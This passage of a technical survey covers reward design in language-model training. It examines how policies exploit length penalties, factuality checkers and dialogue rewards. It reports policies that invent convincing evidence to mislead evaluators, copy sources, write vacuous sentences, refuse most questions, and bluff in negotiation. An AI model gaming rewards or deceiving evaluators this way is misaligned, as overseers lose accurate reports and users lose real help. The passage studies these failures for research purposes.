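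But these tests use a fixed set of texts, and a policy in training will write different ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows why this matters. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a recent reward model and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The deduction shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions it answered in its own words. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the deduction was the cause.

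Lamparth and colleagues say that, with the deduction in place, training pushed the model towards confidence instead of length, and they call this effect *reward bias substitution*. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Caveats and intermediate reasoning take up tokens, so a model trained to use fewer tokens may drop them, and then sound more confident and make more mistakes. In either case, a team that tracked only length and reward would have thought the correction had worked.

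Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of texts can always distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere or went too far, even if every text's true quality is known. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was published with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart, though the corrections may still have worked. They recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two starting models, through training or best-of-n sampling, and measuring how length, confidence, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and correctness change.

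### Wrong answers that persuade evaluators

Length is easy to measure, but it is harder to detect that a policy has become better at hiding its mistakes from the people who judge it. Wen and colleagues tested for this with questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. At an ordinary reading speed, they could read about a fifth of the passage in that time.

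The team trained one policy on a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments and another on a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena. A third policy wrote programs and received a reward of 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests. The team meant this reward to imitate evaluators who write a couple of simple tests. People had ten minutes to judge each program.

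Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators accepted by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, with almost no change in how many were correct. The last two columns show how often evaluators accepted an output that was wrong, on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training:

| Training reward | Evaluators' errors, before | Evaluators' errors, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
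|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy. Both policies invented evidence, but the trained one's was more convincing and included statistics. The trained policy also no longer argued for one answer and then the other. Its programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

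Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the passage, the reward models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable for the policy. When the critics reran the original code, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The programming task had milder problems. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on that task.

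They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage and replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They conclude that the missing text fully explains why the original policy raised its reward without becoming more accurate. However, they also ran a control in which they removed the text again but kept the newer model and their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so something besides the missing text must have contributed to the original decline.

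The original team's response appears in *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that cutting off long inputs is common outside the largest companies, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The second argument is only partly convincing, because even people with three minutes can look up a quotation, which a reward model can't do without the passage.

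The experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy learns to persuade when its reward depends on how an argument sounds, but weak evidence about training in which the reward model has the source in its input. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether their more accurate policy had also become more persuasive on the 28% of questions it still got wrong. Teams can avoid the original problem with fairly little effort by giving the reward model the same document as the policy and checking, before training, how often the software cuts off the relevant part.

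## Summaries and grounded answers scored for factual support

A reward model that takes the source document as input can check a summary against it, but its score also reflects everything else labellers like, including length. A *checker* estimates only the probability that a source text supports a given statement. It needs no human comparisons and, unlike Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward, no reference summary, so a team can train on any document it has.

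### From support to a reward

To compute a typical checker reward, a program splits the text into sentences, and the checker estimates the probability that the source supports each one. The reward is the share of sentences whose probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.5. If a four-sentence summary gets probabilities of 0.97, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.12, three sentences pass and the reward is 0.75.

Some designs split the text further, into single claims. Suppose a summary says "Bad weather grounded the plane in China on Tuesday" and the article never mentions the day. A sentence-level checker should reject the whole sentence, while a claim-level checker would reject only the day. This makes the feedback more precise, but extracting the claims requires another model, which introduces its own errors.

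The share of supported statements measures precision but not recall, the share of the important information that the text includes. A one-sentence summary can therefore earn the full reward if the source supports that sentence.

Support by the source is also different from truth. If the article gives the wrong death toll, a summary that repeats the figure is supported but false. A summary can also add a true fact that isn't in the article. For questions that come without a document, researchers often have the checker search the web or Wikipedia. This brings support closer to truth, but a true claim still fails if the search finds no evidence for it.

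### Entailment rewards for news summaries

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used a simpler version for one-sentence summaries. An entailment classifier took the article and the whole summary as input, and the reward was log p, where p is the classifier's probability that the summary follows from the article. Unlike the log odds in the sentiment task, log p levels off as p approaches 1, so raising p from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds only about 0.01 to the reward.

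They gave the KL penalty a weight of α and the entailment reward a weight of 1 − α, which is equivalent to β = α/(1 − α). The best policy multiplies a summary's probability under the reference model by p⁹ when α = 0.1 and by p⁴ when α = 0.2. A summary with p = 0.9 therefore gains a factor of about 198 over one with p = 0.5 when α = 0.1, but only about 10 when α = 0.2.

The articles came from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories. These are the results for a policy of 11 billion parameters. Three raters judged each summary of 100 articles, and the last two columns show how often they found it fully supported and found that it captured the important content:

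| Training | Accepted by the classifier | ROUGE-1 | Length (tokens) | Supported, raters | Important content, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% |

The two trained policies also used different sampling temperatures. The classifier was useful as a reward, since raters found twice as many summaries supported under the lighter penalty. But it accepted 94.7% of summaries, while raters accepted 56.6%. Part of the gap comes from instructing raters to reject a summary for any slight deviation. The rest consists of errors the classifier did not detect, so the reward did not discourage them.

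One such summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues accept the title as correct but count it as an error, because the article never mentions his job. The classifier accepted most additions of this kind, possibly because it relied on facts from its own training instead of on the article.

To see what the policy had learned, the researchers examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, for example by shortening "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" to "arrested". In another 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

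Raters nevertheless found more of the important content in the shorter summaries, probably because of how XSum was constructed. The dataset uses the opening sentence of each story as the reference summary and removes it from the article, so references often contain facts that the rest of the story doesn't repeat. Raters found only 23.6% of the references supported. A supervised model learns to add such details whether or not it has a basis for them, so much of what the reward removed was probably invented. The fall in ROUGE is hard to interpret for the same reason.

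When the references are sound, the same pressure could remove real information. The smallest policy, with 220 million parameters, already shortened its summaries too much, to about half the length of the references.

### Why copying pays

A policy can also stay safe by copying its source text. The summarisation policy from 2019 learned to copy because labellers rewarded it, but rewards from a checker can produce the same habit without labellers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in systems that retrieve passages for a question and then write an answer of several sentences. Its basic reward, R, is the share of those sentences that the passages support, according to the checker.

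They count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also occurs in the passages. A sentence is *copied* if at least half of its words are, and *authored* otherwise. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a authored, and the checker supports a share s_c of the copied ones and s_a of the authored ones. Then

R = (n_c · s_c + n_a · s_a) / n

Let ρ = n_c/n be the share of copied sentences. (This ρ has nothing to do with the reference model.) Since n_a/n = 1 − ρ,

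R = ρ · s_c + (1 − ρ) · s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The reward therefore rises in a straight line with copying whenever copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones. In answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones. This gives s_a = 0.847 and s_c = 0.958, so

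R = 0.847 + 0.111ρ

An answer with no copied sentences scores 0.847 on average, one with half of its sentences copied scores about 0.90, and one copied throughout scores 0.958. A policy that copies nothing would have to cut its error rate from 15.3% to 9.8% to gain as much as it would by copying half of its sentences, and copying is much easier to learn. On ELI5, a set of open questions from Reddit, the score rose almost twice as steeply with the share of copied sentences, with a slope of 0.209.

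Copying earns a higher reward even when the checker is right. Human labels on another dataset show the same pattern, with errors in 12.2% of newly written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. The passages do support copied sentences, but this is not evidence that the model can be trusted when it writes its own.

### How two penalties moved the problem

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO and tested the model on ASQA. The *vacuous* column in the table gives the share of supported authored sentences that the checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song's release. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

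| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length (words) | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

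Without a penalty, the policy earned a reward of 98.9, nearly the maximum, while losing more than a third of the expected answers. Four fifths of its responses contained no sentence it had written itself. Copying alone can't explain the reward, since even a fully copied answer earns about 95.8 at the original support rates. The policy probably gained the rest by keeping only the safest sentence.

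The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. The model already refused some questions before training, so refusing more often adds little to the penalty. The researchers tested only one value of β, but argue that no other value would remove the problem. Under the formula for the best policy, a larger β reduces both the use of the shortcut and the gain in reward.

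The copy penalty reduced the reward by λ times the share of copied words. The researchers set λ to 0.071, the value of s_c − s_a on the training questions, so that copying would no longer increase the reward. The policy copied much less, but it refused to answer almost two thirds of the questions. Its reward stayed at 92.0, which suggests that the checker marks most refusals as supported.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained without a penalty moved directly to writing vacuous sentences, often "A film was made" or "A song was released." It copied only 4.6% of its words. Its reward was 99.8, but its exact match score was 0.5.

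DPO also increased copying when the preferred answer in each pair was the one with the higher support score. Matching the two answers in each pair for copying reduced the effect, but the copied share still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. One possible reason is that checkers also give higher scores to text that resembles the source without copying it. The checker accepted 91% of the authored sentences closest to a sentence in the passages and 75% of those furthest from one.

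### Credit for each sentence

GRPO adds another problem because it gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer, which barely distinguishes copied sentences from supported sentences that the model wrote itself. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have left the probability of some sentences unchanged because their answer had an average reward. Among the rest, it would have made 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the supported, self-written sentences more probable.

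Pham and colleagues propose *Authored-Sentence Credit* (ASC), which changes both the reward and the comparison. A sentence earns credit only if it is authored, not vacuous and supported. With a threshold of 0.5, the credit for a sentence that passes is

1 + log₂ p

where p is the checker's probability of support. The credit is 0 at the threshold, 0.58 at p = 0.75, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at certainty. The method then turns credits into advantages as GRPO does with rewards, except that it compares each sentence with all the sentences sampled for the same question. Every token takes the advantage of its sentence.

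Take a group of two answers. The first has three supported sentences, one of them copied, so R = 1. The second has two supported sentences of its own and one unsupported sentence, so R = 2/3. If the checker is certain about each sentence, the advantages are:

| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| First answer, authored and supported | +1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, authored and supported | −1 | +0.71 |
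| Second answer, unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and penalises two good ones because of the other sentences they appear with. Under ASC, a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always has the lowest advantage in its group.

The researchers trained four models on two datasets and tested them on those two and three others. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B over all five. The error rate covers only authored sentences, and a different model judged it, one that took no part in training:

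| Training reward | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Length (words) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 97 | 4.9% |
| Share supported | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 83 | 23.3% |
| Share supported, copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 29 | 79.7% |
| Support, scored by sentence | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 92 | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 109 | 0.2% |

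The policy trained with the copy penalty had by far the lowest error rate because it declined four out of five questions. ASC was the only method that both reduced errors and produced more supported sentences. Across all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median reduction in the error rate was 38%, and the median increase in supported authored sentences was 46%.

Scoring by sentence was not enough on its own, as the fourth row shows. Removing only the copy test from ASC raised the copied share to 33%. Removing the test for vacuous sentences raised the error rate on one unfamiliar dataset from 3.7% to 7.5%.

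The direction of change is more reliable than the absolute error rates. The judge counted a sentence as an error only when it was almost certain that the passages did not support it. On ELI5 it found errors in 6.0% of the untrained Qwen model's authored sentences, whereas a separate checker rejected 29.1%. Human annotators who read the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after ASC. The improvement is clear but smaller than it appears from the judge's figures.

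Training with ASC did not clearly improve whole answers. Two language models judging ASC's answers against the untrained model's were evenly split, at 51.0% and 49.1% for ASC. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12. The other rewards did no better than the untrained model according to either language model, and usually did worse.

The copy test compares strings of words, so a policy could learn to paraphrase closely instead of copying. ASC produced fewer near-copies than the untrained model in 17 of the 20 combinations, but longer training might change that. ASC also gives no reward for a refusal, so the policy refused less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the untrained model's refusal. Each of the other methods had only one training run per model.

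Some applications may also need copying. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whom Pham and colleagues cite, train models to copy more so that they invent less. Pham and colleagues concede that a plain support reward is enough where users want verbatim quotation. This seems to overstate what that reward can do, because their own policy trained with it quoted so briefly that it left out many of the expected answers.

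### True claims that do not answer the question

None of ASC's three tests asks whether a sentence is relevant. A supported sentence about the singer's childhood would earn full credit in an answer about the song's release date. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, call such statements *filler* and found that they earn reward in FactGRPO, one of five published training methods that they tried to reproduce. For an answer with T claims, of which S have support from a web search, its reward is

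r = S/(1 + T) + λ₁ log(1 + S) + λ₂ · (relevance, as scored by a language model)

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also increases the reward for longer answers. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73, on the first term. Adding ten true claims about something else raises this to 18/21, or 0.86. The second term rewards them again, although the released settings switch it off. The third term should lower the reward, but it was too weak to matter. In biographies written by the trained model, the reward rose with the number of filler claims, and 36% of the biographies contained at least one.

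It is less clear that training taught the model to write filler. The untrained model averaged 12.0 supported claims per biography, of which 10.6 were relevant. The FactGRPO model averaged 10.1, of which 9.0 were relevant, so the share of filler was about the same. On general instructions, filler rose from about 20% to 25% of supported claims. These shares are upper bounds, because two human annotators agreed with only 55% of the automatic "irrelevant" labels. The reward clearly has the weakness, but there is little sign that the policy exploited it in this short run, which used a tenth of the published number of training steps.

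Brevity and refusal had larger effects. FAITH, a method built around short questions, cut the model's biographies to an average of 0.6 claims. It had the highest precision in the comparison, 0.374 versus 0.351 for the untrained model, but its recall was 0.019. On general instructions, its precision was 0.101 when Amatya and colleagues counted answers without claims as zero, and 0.781 when they excluded those answers. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without the number of claims.

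KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. As with abstention in classification, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The released model declined most questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and its score rose because the metric excludes refusals. Training runs that used the released learning rate, or that skipped an initial supervised stage, collapsed into refusals.

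The researchers also scored every method's answers with every method's reward, and the rankings differed. Only two rewards gave the highest score to the model trained on them, and one of those did so because every other model failed its format check. The reward from another method, FLAME, gave the untrained model a higher score than the FLAME-trained one.

No method substantially improved on the untrained model in four common tests with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The comparison used small adapters, a single run per method and less training than the original papers, so it doesn't prove that the methods fail at full scale. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.

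### Rewards for coverage, agreement and later use

The direct remedy for brevity is to reward recall, which requires a list of what a good answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build the list from the model's own knowledge. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the base model, extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia and keep the important ones that it supports. During training, another model marks each item on this checklist as matched, contradicted or missing:

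recall reward = matched / (matched + contradicted + missing)

precision reward = matched / (matched + contradicted)

A third reward covers claims outside the checklist. A small model, trained on claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, scores each claim in the answer for truth, and the reward is the average score. All the searching is done before training, which keeps training fast.

Whether a short answer can outscore a full one still depends on the weights. Suppose a checklist has ten items. A full answer matches six, contradicts one and misses three, and its claims average 0.8 for truth. A one-sentence answer matches one item and gets a perfect score for truth. With equal weights, the full answer scores (0.60 + 0.86 + 0.80)/3 = 0.75, and the short one scores (0.10 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.70. A modest cut in the weight for recall would reverse the order.

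Li and colleagues report that rewarding precision alone consistently reduced recall, and that their combined reward gave the best balance between precision and recall. The checklist can contain only facts that the base model produced in one of its eight answers, so the recall reward encourages a model to include more of the facts it can already produce, but can't teach it new ones.

Another approach uses several checkers because each one is unreliable. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, generate two similarly worded summaries of a document and score both with two checkers, one for similarity in meaning to the source and one for entailment. They keep the pair for DPO only if both checkers score the same summary higher, which avoids having to choose weights for combining the scores.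 They report better factual consistency for models from 406 million to 7 billion parameters.

If two checkers are each wrong on a quarter of the pairs, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 62.5% of pairs and are wrong on only a tenth of those. But keeping only the pairs they agree on does not remove mistakes they share. All three checkers that Pham and colleagues tested rated copied sentences as supported more often than authored ones, so agreement between checkers may select the summary that stays closer to the source. Pairing similar summaries should limit this, but the DPO run with matched copying suggests that some of the bias toward copying would remain.

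A summary that serves as a system's memory has a more specific purpose, which is to help with whatever comes next. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, train a model to update a short running summary as it reads a scientific paper or follows a conversation. One part of the reward measures how much the summary helps a second model to predict a later target, such as the answer to a question about the paper:

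log [ q(target | summary) / q(target) ]

If the second model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 without the summary and 0.6 with it, the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. Subtracting the log probability without the summary prevents a useless summary from earning reward just because the question is easy.

Used alone, this term can reward fabrication, because the policy can write plausible text that makes the target more likely but has no basis in its input, much like the exaggerated claims in LinkedIn's profiles. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a consistency term, which rewards a summary for making the latest input and the previous summary easier to predict. They report better factual grounding than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

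A summary that repeats the latest input word for word would also score well on the consistency term, because it makes that input easy to predict. The limit on the summary's length and the reward for later usefulness both discourage such copying. Errors may be harder to remove once they enter the memory, because each new summary is scored partly on its consistency with the previous one.

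## Dialogue rewards written by hand or read from conversation logs

A reply in a conversation, like an update to a running summary, is valuable partly for what it makes possible later. For example, asking which day a customer wants to travel is useful only because the answer is needed to book the ticket. A dialogue reward therefore has to cover several turns, and its most important part often comes only at the end.

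In dialogue, the other speaker is part of the *environment*, meaning everything outside the policy's control that affects the outcome. Unlike the article in a summarisation task, which stays the same whatever the policy writes, the user's next message depends on the policy's last one, so conversation logs don't record how people would have answered replies they never received. Teams can train with live users, which is slow and expensive, with a program that imitates users, or on logs, using a method designed for logged data.

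Training usually aims to raise the *return*, a sum of the rewards from all T turns:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If only the last reward is nonzero, you can't tell from the return which replies led to it, and working that out is called *credit assignment*.

The right reward also depends on the kind of dialogue system. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (Patlan, Tripathi and Korde, 2021) describes form-filling systems that lose reward for each extra question, and chat systems that gain reward for a longer conversation.

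### A bonus for success and a cost per turn

Booking systems usually receive a bonus for completing the task and a small penalty for each turn. *BBQ-Networks* (Lipton, Li and colleagues, 2017) used this reward for cinema tickets, and *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Shi and Yu, 2018) describes a similar one for bus times. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) used one for finding restaurants and laptops.

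The turn cost can make giving up pay better than finishing. Let B be the bonus for success, F the penalty for failure and c the cost of a turn. Suppose that finishing would take n more turns and succeed with probability p, while giving up takes one turn. Without discounting, the expected rewards are

finishing: pB − (1 − p)F − cn

giving up: −F − c

Finishing is better only if p is above c(n − 1)/(B + F). If a complicated request needs 12 more turns and has an even chance of success, finishing under the restaurant and laptop reward earns 10 − 12 = −2 on average. Giving up earns −1. The last column shows how likely success must be for a 12-turn attempt to be worthwhile:

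| Task | Success | Failure | Each turn | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and laptops | +20 | 0 | −1 | 55% |
| Bus times | +20 | −10 | −1 | 37% |
| Cinema tickets | +40 | −10 | −1 | 22% |

Discounting can change whether an agent gains by giving up early. Shi and Yu used γ = 0.9, so the discounted penalties in an endless conversation add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the same as the penalty for failing at once. With those settings, giving up is never better than carrying on.

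Casanueva and colleagues trained several methods on 18 simulated tasks. In half of the tasks, a policy-gradient method called A2C had an average reward below −1 after 4,000 dialogues, so a policy that gave up by saying goodbye in its first turn would have scored higher. In the worst case, A2C averaged −6.0 and succeeded in 27.3% of dialogues. A hand-written policy succeeded in 89.6% of dialogues on the same task, so the task was feasible.

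The risk is greatest early in training. In Lipton and colleagues' experiments, a learner that explored at random never completed a booking in thousands of dialogues. When every dialogue fails, the rewards differ only because some dialogues are shorter, so the learner is trained to fail as quickly as possible. They solved the problem by adding 100 dialogues from a simple rule-based system to the training data. That system succeeded only 18.3% of the time, but even one successful dialogue could be enough to start learning.

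Giving up quickly is sometimes right, such as when no bus goes where the user wants. But the designer should deliberately set the penalty for each turn relative to the reward for a booking, and check that ratio against the longest request the system should handle.

The reward also depends on how success is defined. In one of Shi and Yu's sample dialogues, the system asks for the travel time twice, the user complains "You already knew that!", and the search finds no matching bus. The dialogue still earns 17 points because the system completes its search and loses only one point for each of the three earlier turns.

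### Credit for single replies

Shi and Yu tried to give more informative credit by rewarding each turn according to the user's sentiment. They labelled 517 turns from calls to a bus information line, of which 253 were negative and only 10 positive. A classifier trained on these labels gives probabilities for negative, neutral and positive sentiment, and the reward for an ordinary turn is

−5·P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10·P(positive)

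The users in training were simulated, so the researchers took the sentiment from similar moments in real calls. Only 36% of turns had a match. For the others, the best version deducted 2.5 points for a repeated question and 1 point otherwise, plus another point whenever the user interrupted. This version raised the final success rate from 92.4% to 94.3% and shortened the dialogues.

However, a version that filled the gaps with sentiment from randomly chosen moments reached 93.8%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a larger average penalty per turn rather than from responding to users' feelings. If negative and neutral sentiment are equally likely, the formula deducts an average of 3 points per turn instead of the usual 1.

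The sentiment reward can also favour replies that please the user without helping. If a compliment makes positive and neutral sentiment equally likely, the turn earns 4.5 points. Postponing a successful booking by one turn loses only 2 points to discounting, so a system that could keep its users cheerful would earn more by delaying the booking. The deduction for repeated questions is also risky, because a system that misheard an answer needs to ask again. When Shi and Yu raised this deduction from 5 to 10, the success rate fell sharply.

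*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses one reward for the emotion that a single reply produces in the user, and another for success and efficiency over the whole dialogue. Separate networks estimate the long-term outcome at each turn, and a weighted sum combines the two signals. The weight determines how much task success the policy may give up for a pleasant reply.

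A simple reward can work better than a detailed one. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) compared two designs. One gave every turn a reward of 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed. The other gave 0.1 for each request for information, deducted 0.5 for each repetition and added the share of the task completed. Both improved on supervised training, but the simple reward gave the best results, even with both rewards on the same scale. The detailed reward can also give a policy 0.1 for asking a needless question.

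Another option is to learn how much each turn contributed. *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (2021) gives an example of a tourist talking to an information centre. The learned reward is highest for the turn that completes the transaction and second highest for the turn that collects the necessary information. The polite closing turn gets about a tenth as much. Supervised training would weight that closing turn heavily, because almost every conversation has one.

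### Negotiating with a simulated partner

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) uses a reward that is easy to calculate but does not measure the quality of the language. Two speakers divide a small set of books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and a speaker's reward is the value of the items they receive. Both get 0 if they fail to agree.

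The researchers first trained a model on 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved it with reinforcement learning against a copy of itself. When both copies learned, their messages diverged from human language. The paper reports this only briefly, but it is unsurprising, because a private code that both copies understand earns as much reward as English. To prevent the divergence, Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed and added one supervised update after every four reinforcement learning updates. Like the supervised loss for ROUGE-trained summaries, this kept the text close to human writing.

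They also tested *planning*, in which the model drafts 10 replies, simulates five continuations of each and sends the reply with the best average result. These are the models' average scores and the shares of negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Model | Score, simulated partner | Deals, simulated partner | Score, people | Deals, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
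| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 1.7 points against the simulated partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The reinforcement learning model scored slightly higher on the deals it closed (6.4 compared with 6.2), but it closed fewer deals. People also scored lower against it, averaging 5.0 points compared with 5.8 against the supervised model.

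The models that used training or planning to earn more points often repeated the same demand in different words. The simulated partner tended to give in, whereas people often walked away with nothing. The model that combined both methods sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from the supervised data that such phrases usually end a negotiation. The models also claimed to want items that were worth no points to them and later gave them up as a concession. All of these replies can raise the reward, which includes no penalty for them.

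This comparison measures points rather than satisfaction, but it shows how badly a simulated partner can predict what people will accept. Satisfaction may be even harder to predict, because a simulated user has no feelings to measure, only a score assigned by its program or a judge. Patlan and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted measure of a simulator's quality.

The choice of simulated user can also change which method looks best. Casanueva and colleagues created an "unfriendly" group of simulated users who rarely volunteered information. On the laptop task with 15% recognition errors, one method's success rate fell from 68.3% with standard users to 39.5% with unfriendly ones, while another's hardly changed, from 76.6% to 75.8%. Comparisons of rewards or methods should therefore include several kinds of simulated user.

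Recent work scores more complicated outcomes but keeps the same basic design. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) defines a score at the end of each dialogue for three tasks. Its numerical ratings are averages of three judgements.

| Task | Score | Unwanted reply that could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Improvement in mood and hope (0 to 4) plus feasibility of a plan (0 to 4), divided by 8 | Reassurance that ignores a serious problem |
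| Persuasion | 1 for a clear, voluntary commitment that the user doesn't withdraw, otherwise 0 | A false claim that makes the request more convincing |
| Bargaining | How far the price moves from the seller's target towards the buyer's, from 0 to 1 | An invented offer from another seller |

If a seller wants $100 and the buyer wants to pay $60, a price of $80 scores 0.5. A price of $100 scores 0, the same as a failed negotiation. A buyer trained on this score loses nothing by refusing to pay full price, even if the person it represents badly needs the item. Giving any acceptable deal a positive minimum score could avoid this.

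### Three properties of a good conversation

Casual conversation has no completed task, such as a deal or booking, to reward. Early chat models trained to predict the next line of dialogue often replied "I don't know", which fits almost any message, and two such models talking to each other soon repeated themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) introduced a handwritten reward with three terms to correct both problems.

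The first term is *ease of answering*. The researchers listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and rewarded a message a for making them improbable:

r₁ = − average over the dull replies s of [ log p(s|a) / length of s ]

Here p is the probability under the supervised model. Halving the per-token probability of every dull reply raises r₁ by log 2, or 0.69.

The second term, *information flow*, penalises a speaker for saying much the same thing twice in a row:

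r₂ = − log cos(h, h′)

The vectors h and h′ represent the meaning of the speaker's last two messages, and their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The reward is 0.11 when the cosine is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

The third term is *semantic coherence*. It rewards a message that is probable after the previous two turns, and from which another model could guess the message q that it answers:

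r₃ = log p(a | previous two turns) / length of a + log p_back(q|a) / length of q

The complete reward is

r = 0.25·r₁ + 0.25·r₂ + 0.5·r₃

Undesirable replies can raise each term. Adding a question to the end of a message may make "I have no idea" a less likely answer without improving the message. A sudden change of subject raises information flow, which has no upper limit. In the example above, moving from a cosine of 0.9 to 0.1 adds 0.55 to the total reward, so the total still rises unless r₃ falls by more than 1.10. Repeating the user's message makes that message easy to predict from the reply, which raises the second part of the coherence term.

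For training, two copies of the model talked to each other, starting from lines of film and television subtitles. The conversations lasted two turns at first and later up to five. Every reply shared in the total reward of its conversation, so a question could earn credit for the answers it led to. The researchers had first trained the model on the coherence term alone, and they used that version as their main comparison.

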